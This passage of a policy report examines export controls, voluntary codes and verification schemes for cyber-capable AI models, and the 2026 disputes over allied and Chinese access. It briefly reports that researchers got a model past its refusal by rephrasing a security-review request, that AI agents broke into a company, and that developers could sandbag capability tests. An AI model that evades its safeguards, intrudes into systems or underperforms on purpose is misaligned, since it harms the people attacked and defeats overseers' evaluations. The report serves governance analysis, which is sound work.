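| Anyone the company has reason to know will attack a system without its owner's permission | Yes |

Governments kept the definition of intrusion software through these changes. They made the control workable mainly by adding conditions about who receives the tool and whether the target's owner has agreed. The rules for staff are also far more lenient than those in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which initially covered all the company's foreign employees.

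The American rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar first agreed on the control (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception*, 2022). The spyware market kept going during that time. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes a project that mapped 435 companies, investors and other entities in 42 countries. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found that the rector of the University of Belgrade was hacked in 2026 with Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group.

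The control gave governments a way to stop sales, but it made little difference when they did not want to. A company must ask for a licence to export a listed product, and the government can still grant it. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, whereas Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed sales of Pegasus.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began a voluntary alternative, the Pall Mall Process, in London in February 2024. It brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners to deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that covers spyware and other hacking tools and services for sale.

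The first main result of the Pall Mall Process was a code for governments. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes the code as "voluntary and non-binding" and makes recommendations to states as regulators of the market, as customers and as users of the tools. The French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) reports that 45 states and international organisations attended the April 2025 Paris conference that produced the code.

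Only 21 governments, including France, Britain and Japan, endorsed the code at first, and the number later rose to 25. The United States, Israel, China and Russia were not among the original supporters. *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* (Martin, 2025) reported that participants also doubted whether they could win over the industry.

On 11 November 2026, 14 governments adopted a second text, this one addressed to companies. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the text asks companies to vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. AI developers already take similar steps in their own access schemes. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply has to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

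The United States joined Britain and France in backing the guidelines, which human-rights groups said did not go far enough (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). American support matters because the United States is a large buyer and can refuse to deal with companies that ignore the guidelines. But companies can't vet customers without knowing who they are, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies the secrecy of brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy.

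Voluntary texts are not especially quick to produce, even though they avoid long disputes over legal definitions. The Pall Mall Process took 14 months to produce a code for states and another 19 to produce guidelines for companies. In 2026, each window for controlling AI models lasted less than five months.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nobody could recall PGP once it was on the internet, but Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June 2026. Some spyware companies have a weaker form of this power because their products need the seller's servers or a steady supply of new exploits.

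In the 1990s, authorities could not see who was using an exported copy of the encryption program PGP, or for what. An exporter of ordinary software has to decide whom to trust before the sale. The developer of a hosted model can log its use, so it can give more people access and then remove those who abuse it.

Open-weight models have neither advantage, so the encryption precedent fits them well. Fewer people can afford to produce one than could write an encryption program, but once released, the model is just as easy to copy.

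The precedent also applies to what a hosted model produces. If a customer has already obtained a working exploit, the developer can close the account but can't take the exploit back. The Wassenaar entry may not cover the exploit, since it controls the tools that generate and direct intrusion software but not the intrusion software itself. A cyber-capable model can generate such software, but only a variant tuned for security work is likely to count as "specially designed" for the purpose.

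## What an agreement would have to define and check

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to get their control on hacking tools right. Governments that wanted to restrict cyber-capable models would have to define a product that changes every few months, and then check whether the other signatories were complying. They could define the covered models by training compute, general capability, or performance in hacking tests.

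### Training computation

The 2025 diffusion rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just under the threshold, while training the same model on 34 trillion tokens would put it just over.

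A developer can calculate how many operations a model's training will take before it begins, so a government could use this figure to decide early which models to watch. But the figure has become a poor guide to ability. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many had needed far fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

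In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Mythos, to have exceeded the line. He guessed that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could produce an equally strong model with a third as many. If he is right, a line at 10²⁶ would cover the first model with a dangerous skill but could miss the next one. If methods became three times as efficient every year, negotiators would have to lower the line to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering the same ability. By then it would apply to many more developers.

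Only the developer knows the true figure, and it has several ways to reduce it. It can distil another company's model, whose training would not count towards the developer's total. It can also do more of the arithmetic in a less precise number format, which takes less computing power, so the rule would have to specify how to count such operations.

### General capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure that takes better methods into account. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model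 learns from a huge body of text.

Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They wanted to pace AI development, not decide who may use it, but an access agreement could use the same measurements.

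Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's own, but he raised three objections to a limit based on loss. First, he argued that loss does not capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index.

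| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. This mismatch matters particularly for hacking, because Z.ai taught GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

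Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he says a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour.

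Perplexity still has an advantage over counting operations. An employee of the evaluator METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than computation alone, because much recent progress has come from efficiency.

But an outside body would struggle to measure a model's loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that nobody else can repeat OpenAI's test, because the company calculates loss on its own internal source code. Anthropic uses different data and units. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on and access to the raw pretrained model, which customers never see.

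Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training is complete. That would fix the first problem, but his own scores are no easier to check. The reference page *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and added mostly private tests, so its results are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Public tests become less informative as models eventually approach the maximum score. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the best score rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to about 90 per cent in 2025. Because about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, the test could measure little further improvement.

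### Tested cyber skill

A hacking test measures the capability that governments want to restrict. The British and American institutes and specialist companies such as Irregular can run one if the developer gives them a version of the model without safeguards. They would first have to agree on the test conditions because, as RUSI notes, results depend on the tools used with the model and the operator's skill.

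The budget for each run matters just as much. If AISI had stopped every run on Zero Energy at $100, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least half of them instead of none, because its median run cost $168. Chance also affects the result when each run is long and testers can afford only a few. Suppose an agreement covered any model that finished The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten and not being covered.

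A developer could also cheat by sandbagging, or making a model perform below its real ability during a test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) lists this among the open problems of model evaluation. Even honest developers may not give testers enough access. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't define it, and RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to admit the European AI Office because it is also their regulator. In early 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. The institutes have since built much harder tests, but models have quickly beaten those too.

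Negotiators would probably do best to require tests of hacking ability for models above a low threshold of training compute, and to decide which models to restrict based on the results. If a developer published the weights of a model below the threshold, anyone could test it. The main gap would be a closed model trained with less compute than the threshold that specialises in hacking and serves only a few customers.

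### Why nuclear inspectors have an easier task

The smaller the penalty for cheating, the more reliable the checks must be. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gained 1.3 by releasing its model while the other state restricted, and a penalty of 1.5 was enough to deter it, assuming the other state always noticed. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 2.6. With the penalty still at 1.5, they would have to catch about 87 per cent. They would also have to catch them quickly, because both control windows of 2026 lasted less than six months.

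Nuclear inspectors can reach high confidence because they can weigh the material they track. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105 left. If inspectors find 97, 8 kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for one bomb. This accounting does not work for model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

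In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found further differences between inspecting weapons and inspecting AI. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to judge how dangerous a capability is. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules for chemical inspections have changed little since 1997, but AI inspectors would need new rules every 6 to 24 months.

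The treaties are also precedents for who might do the inspecting. In bilateral agreements, the two sides almost always inspected each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) suggests that a third country, Australia, could provide verification for AI. China would be unlikely to accept this, because Australia shares intelligence with the United States and has signed the San Francisco Declaration.

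States that cannot agree on inspections can still ban the activities they can detect without them. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. That August, the two governments and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

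Publishing a model's weights is as easy to detect as an atmospheric nuclear test. Two governments could agree on a minimum delay before publication, like the two weeks Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3. Each could check the other's compliance without sending inspectors. Private transfers of weights and sales to unvetted customers would be much harder to detect.

### What an inspector could examine

For a closed model, an inspector would need several kinds of evidence, because each leaves something out.

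| Evidence | What it shows | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting records | Whom the developer approved, and why | Customers' identities, including security agencies | Companies have them, in no common format |
| Usage logs | What approved users ask the model to do | Business secrets and unpatched flaws | Companies have most of them; sharing them safely needs new systems |
| Proof of the model served | Whether customers get the model that inspectors tested | Little, if it reveals only a digital fingerprint | Needs special hardware in data centres |
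| Chip and data-centre monitoring | Large training runs and total computing capacity | Sites and perhaps military work | Satellites can see buildings now; detailed checks are years away |
| Joint tests | What the model can do without safeguards | The model's strengths and weaknesses | Britain and the United States already run them |
| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed and reported | Security weaknesses | The EU requires some; definitions are unsettled |

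Vetting records can show that a developer checked the customers on its list, but not that it has no others. A rival government could test the vetting without permission by applying under a false identity or buying access from a reseller. Getting access would show that the vetting is weak, although a few failed attempts would prove little.

Usage logs would provide more information, but they are among the most dangerous records to share. When a bank uses a model to test its network, the log may describe every vulnerability the bank has not yet fixed. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that shows compliance can also make a state less secure. They propose a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have inspected. Suppose American inspectors wanted to know whether any unapproved account had asked a Chinese model for exploits in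 October. The data centre could run an agreed program over the logs and release only the number of such requests.

The developer might leave some logs out. If devices on the chips measured the total work the chips had done, inspectors could compare that total with the logs, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with its plutonium. If the chips had done 100 units of work and the logs accounted for only 90, inspectors could ask the developer about the other 10.

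Inspectors would also need proof of which model was running. A developer could show them a heavily filtered model and give its customers a different one. Anthropic's unannounced downgrades of some Fable 5 users in June showed how easy a hidden switch is. One remedy is a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors would still need trustworthy hardware to confirm that the fingerprinted model had produced the answers.

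Monitoring chips would help most in verifying rules on training and least in verifying rules on access, because a busy data centre looks the same from outside whoever its customers are. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort, even assuming that developers would learn to spread training over many small sites. They thought states could immediately verify agreements to provide technology if the supplier accepted the risk of misuse. It is easier for an ally to check that it has received the access it was promised than for a rival to check that everyone else has been refused.

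Incident reports would reveal some of what the other methods miss, including misuse by a developer's own staff or agents. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but on one reading its definition excludes incidents that cause no physical damage. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission's guidelines therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure. A company that hides an incident may still be caught if the victim reports it.

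### What the AI security institutes already do

Government AI institutes already do part of this work. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, several countries set up a network of these institutes to share information about capability tests. The British and American institutes went further and tested Kimi K3 together. They needed no agreement with China because Moonshot was already offering the model online. AISI's early test of GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, required OpenAI's consent.

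Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership, which dates from 2024, on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for compatible security standards and regular exchanges about new capabilities, risks and testing methods. The two governments could share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are still only exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

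If the British and Canadian institutes used the same test, a Canadian official could rely on a British result instead of asking a developer to repeat the work. That would help governments decide which models an agreement should cover. But the partnership does not let either institute inspect a company's customer records, and neither country produces the leading closed models. Five Eyes channels would not work for checks that China had to trust.

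Companies may admit outside evaluators before governments require it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators could also check vetting records without sending customers' names to a foreign government. Before relying on their findings, another state would want a say in choosing them and a guarantee that Anthropic could not dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

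### The case for verifiable limits and the doubts about it

In November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argued for a US-China agreement in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, on the grounds that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. The second part of their proposal, which argues that outsiders could verify such limits, is more disputed.

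Research on verification describes what inspectors might be able to do in the future more than what they could do today. Harack and colleagues think robust checks on data centres are possible, but only after governments have paid for the equipment and installed it. Kaplan's disclosure makes the job harder, because a secret project that needs less computation is easier to hide. Even *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty with much stricter limits, accepts that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

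Other critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers whose authors consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AI that matches human ability across most tasks. These objections apply most strongly to limits on what states may build. An access agreement would let both governments keep developing models for their own use and restrict only who else gets them, so they would give up less. It would still require them to reveal something about their most valuable systems, and a government that expects its rival to cheat may not think that worthwhile.

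In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a comparison with nuclear verification, Panda (2026) recommends starting the technical work even while a political agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. The 1987 missile treaty is a precedent. Harack and colleagues say it became possible partly because new ways to verify missiles had given negotiators more options.

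## The bargain among allies over trusted access

An ally can easily check that it has access to the model it was promised, but not that the access will last another month. In June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models without warning, and partner governments have wanted firmer terms ever since.

### What each side can trade

The United States can offer use of a restricted model during the control window, when access is most valuable. In return, partners can promise to keep the model secure. An intruder could steal a login from any foreign bank or grid operator with access, or an employee could sell one, so a partner would vet staff, guard accounts and report misuse. It could also match American controls on China. Partners also bring paying customers, and engineers who find flaws in software that Americans use too.

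Washington would get some of this without an agreement. A Danish engineer who finds a flaw in Windows will tell Microsoft, because only Microsoft can fix it. Allies' security commitments are worth more to Washington, since American officials reportedly worried in June that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China.

Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* compares Washington's position with its earlier dilemma over advanced chips. A total ban protects the technology for a while but pushes allies towards alternatives, while full openness makes it more likely that people Washington distrusts will get the capability. Conditional access is the compromise, but it ranks allies by how much Washington trusts them.

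### The "trusted partners" idea at Evian

The leaders of the G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, beginning three days after the order against Anthropic. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted American models.

It is unclear who first proposed the idea. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites a diplomatic source who said that a number of delegates raised it around the opening dinner, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the order. A second source said that the partners could be countries or companies. If France were on the list, a French hospital could expect to qualify, whereas a list of companies would leave each choice to Washington. Ten days later Lutnick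 drew up a list of companies and agencies, apparently all American.

French President Emmanuel Macron made the most forceful public case for access. According to Newsday (2026), he said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called the ban "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government suddenly cut off access. He wanted security agencies to cooperate directly, and promised more money for French AI in case they did not.

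The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told the other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europe needed to catch up on technology. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that she praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, and argued that European access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems were interconnected. For example, an attacker who gets into a German bank may be able to reach an American one.

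The American side revealed little in public. During the summit, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from the conservative American outlet Human Events, carried a report that the administration would refuse access. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), President Trump said that the United States was far ahead of everyone and that Europe was losing its way "entrepreneurially".

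In their statement on the economy, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the risks and opportunities of AI, and asked the group's cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". They did not mention access to models. The American restriction on Fable and Mythos was still in force when they called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage was mainly about energy. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further commitment to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. Such standards would help governments agree on how dangerous a model is, but would not help them agree on who may use it.

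Macron expected progress on access within weeks of the summit, but no G7 scheme is publicly known to have taken effect by early December. The United States has a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes the programme as poorly understood outside the administration, which has not published terms on which an allied government could join.

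### The Five Eyes and NATO statements

On 22 June, with the ban still in force, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They also urged defenders to adopt AI tools, because attackers were already using them.

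The five countries' advice did not discuss access to restricted models. A power company in New Zealand could follow all of it and still have no lawful way to use two of the strongest tools. The five countries evidently share warnings more readily than models, perhaps because a country gives up little by sharing a warning.

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) predicted that governments would argue about access in the corridors but hardly mention it officially. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said before the summit that allies could use every capability their adversaries had if they moved first.

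As predicted, NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* says only that the allies are building a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". It does not say whose models these would be, or what would happen if the supplier's government withdrew one. If several armies came to rely on the same American model, a single order could cut them all off at once.

### Who got access, and when

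Britain has had the best access of any ally. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, reviewed Fable 5 before its release. In late September, however, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the institute new models before launch. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the administration reasoned that the United States should test the models first because their developers are American. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1.

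The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Two days earlier, a new White House task force had told developers to report security incidents, and Reuters saw the reversal as a sign of a softer line on international safety work. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. The interruption lasted only about two weeks but showed that even the closest ally had no guaranteed access. The arrangement covers only testing, so it doesn't let a British hospital use the model to look for flaws in its own systems.

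By early June, OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, and Anthropic had offered the EU Mythos after weeks of talks. The American order ended Anthropic's offer within days. When the order was lifted, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) assumed that the EU would regain access.

That seems to have been too optimistic. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of the Axios article, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 1 July that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing. Meanwhile, the EU was using GPT-5.5-Cyber. If the EU's cybersecurity agency did join in June, the question was still open for the Commission. The EU was also negotiating a wider dialogue with Washington on advanced models, chips and cybersecurity,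 but Regnier ruled out one possible concession by saying that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

Japan and other partner countries got access through individual organisations. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times source who said Glasswing's second round included organisations in Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight European countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these new organisations, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing software suppliers by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but few organisations in a country the size of Estonia could come close to that figure unless they sold their software abroad.

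Ten days after the announcement, the order barred all of these foreign partners from the newer Mythos 5. Once the order was lifted, Anthropic began working with the US government to extend access to international partners. Omran Sharaf, a senior diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help shape the controls as well as get access, so that both sides would apply similar standards.

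### Did the cut-off damage American credibility?

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States has undermined its own effort to get other countries to build on American AI and reject Chinese AI. They will not do so, he argues, if a developer can secretly weaken a model or the government can restrict it without warning. Elly Rostoum of CEPA similarly concludes that Washington has shown it can unilaterally use access as a foreign-policy tool.

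Allies also see the order in light of other events. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* lists it alongside the temporary withdrawal of intelligence support from Ukraine and the start of the Iran war without notice to European governments. If all of these events contribute to allies' distrust, better rules on AI would remove only part of it.

The case for the pause begins with the administration's earlier strategy, which Ferren describes as having American companies and agencies repair as much software as possible before adversaries had similar models. Then outsiders gained unauthorised access to a restricted model, and someone found a way past the safeguards of a public one. Officials could reasonably fear that attackers would now have the capability while the repairs were still under way, and the White House called the order a last resort.

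The public evidence doesn't show that the danger was that great. Anthropic gave the research behind the order to the security expert Katie Moussouris to review. Fable had refused to review flawed code for security problems, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. Rostoum points out that defenders do this every day. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic chose her as the reviewer, but the government has disclosed nothing that contradicts her.

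The order probably did only modest direct harm to foreign defenders. At an illustrative rate of patching half the remaining systems every three months, a partner would have protected 68 per cent of them over the full Mythos 5 window and 63 per cent after losing 18 days to the order. Distrust could do more harm. If the same partner spent the first two months of the next such window arranging a fallback before it was willing to rely on the American model, it would protect just under half. A short pause can therefore be defensible as an emergency measure and still do considerable harm because of how the government carried it out.

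### Making a promise of access believable

An American promise of access faces what economists call a commitment problem. Washington gains from making the promise before partners have aligned their policies and bought the service. Later, when someone finds a dangerous jailbreak, cutting off foreigners may be the easiest response. American officials would take the blame for a leak, but hardly anyone in Washington would blame them for an unpatched server in Rotterdam. Partners can foresee this, so they may doubt even a president's sincere promise.

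Warning time would help more than reassurance, because a partner with time to switch needs much less trust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American model is worth 10 a year to a foreign utility and the best open-weight substitute is worth 7. A sudden cut-off costs the utility 20, because repairs stop halfway and its staff have to rebuild their tools. The utility will choose the American model only if it puts the chance of a cut-off that year below 15 per cent. If a month's notice reduces the cost to 5, that threshold rises to 60 per cent.

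| Measure | What a partner gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | It can qualify before a model comes out | Washington can rewrite them |
| Notice period | Time to finish repairs and switch | Officials can call anything an emergency |
| Contract terms | A refund or an older model after a cut-off | The developer must still obey its government |
| Treaty | Breaking the promise becomes more costly | Negotiation may outlast the control window |
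| Locally hosted copy | The model keeps running | A thief has another place to steal the weights |

A notice period needs an exception, because a month's warning would also give anyone misusing the model another month to do so. A narrow exception could let the developer block a stolen account at once, while still requiring the government to give notice before cutting off a whole country. American law currently makes such notice hard to guarantee, because the Commerce Department's letters to individual companies take effect immediately.

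A contract can't stop a government order, but it can commit the company to a fallback. Anthropic could agree, for example, to move a customer to an older model that the order does not cover. A treaty would offer stronger protection but needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and a later president can easily abandon a less formal agreement. Negotiators would have to agree on a standing procedure that covers all new models, because talks about any one model would probably finish after its capability had spread.

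A copy on the partner's own servers gives the most protection, because Washington could not switch off a model running in a data centre that the German government controlled. But moving the weights abroad would probably count as an export even under a narrow reading of American law, and one theft could end the control window for everybody. As a compromise, the developer could encrypt the copy and renew its key every 90 days. If Washington then forbade a renewal, the partner would have the rest of the 90 days to prepare, without having to rely on anyone's promise. The security risk also falls as open-weight models catch up, though the developer would still have commercial secrets to protect.

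Commercial pressure may give partners some protection without any agreement. Macron's warning about lost value applies to companies that need foreign customers, and Chatham House notes that two of the largest are close to going public. This pressure did not prevent the June order, though it may have helped shorten it.

### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers are states with some economic or diplomatic weight but no developer at the frontier. In June, Chatham House wrote that they could align with the United States or China, offering a company public data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or they could coordinate with one another. Chatham House prefers coordination because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The EU's experience soon supported this view, as the Commission was still asking for access to Mythos about a week after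 the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration.

Chatham House's plan builds on the existing network of AI institutes, whose members include Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Members would share information about threats, send response teams across borders and bargain with developers as a bloc. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for emergencies. One of the plan's precedents is the worm that disrupted English hospitals in 2017 and spread to more than 200,000 computers before a researcher found a way to switch it off. The researcher did not need privileged access to a secret tool, so the example is a better argument for cooperation in a crisis than for collective bargaining over models.

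These countries' bargaining power depends on what they can credibly threaten to withhold. Their strongest threat would be to stop supplying the chip industry, but such a large threat is hard to believe in a dispute about a few weeks of access. A boycott would damage their own companies and reduce the supply of the computing they want to use. American law also applies to many of the chipmaking machines, and Japan and South Korea have just promised in the San Francisco Declaration to protect the same supply chain.

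Withholding public contracts would be a more proportionate threat. If the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain all refused to buy models that lacked a notice period and a fallback, American developers would have a strong reason to press Washington for rules that let them offer both. A small country that made the same demand alone could lose its supplier.

Allies can offer technical help more easily than they can withhold it. Few governments could build a test as demanding as the British institute's Zero Energy. The institute's skill may have contributed to the American reversal in October, although the administration did not publicly explain the decision. Countries without such an institute could contribute staff or test networks to a shared one.

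Allies can also look for AI models outside the United States. During the Evian summit, China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this offer with the G7's talk of trusted partners. Chinese open-weight models give a middle power an alternative, but using them would weaken its offer to align with Washington on China. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the summit that democracies should also produce the second most capable AI. That policy would benefit his company and take years to carry out. One of his Cohere colleagues described to Axios a mixed approach in which governments join Pax Silica, use American technology where they can and "build around" what they can't get.

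The greatest obstacle to a common front is its members' unequal access to American models. Britain would be asked to risk its early access to help countries that have none, and the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals, which let it reward one partner at a time. Britain would lose less by joining a common demand for notice periods than by joining a boycott, and the interruption in September gave it its own reason to want notice periods.

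## The bargain between the United States and China

An agreement among American allies would leave the largest gap because it would not cover Chinese developers, who published the models that closed both control windows of 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times that year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents but have announced no rule on who may use a model.

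### Shared fears and separate aims

Both governments worry about what others might do with AI. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the dangers of AI agents that nobody controls and of cyber or biological attacks by non-state actors. A ransomware gang with a good open-weight model can attack hospitals in either country with equal ease.

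Both governments also have reason to fear that an accident will be mistaken for an attack. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have blamed the US government and retaliated before anyone could explain what had happened.

Bessent told Axios that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He cited an incident in which Moonshot's model, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. But he has an interest in portraying Beijing as ready to deal, and Beijing could prevent such leaks without restricting what it publishes. China's spy chief has warned that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the Communist Party, a fear Washington does not share.

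The two governments also hack each other. In 2023 American agencies disclosed that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into power, water and transport networks. In October 2025 China accused the NSA of breaking into its national timekeeping centre. Neither government is likely to give up such operations or deny its own hackers the best models, so a realistic agreement would cover only everyone else's access.

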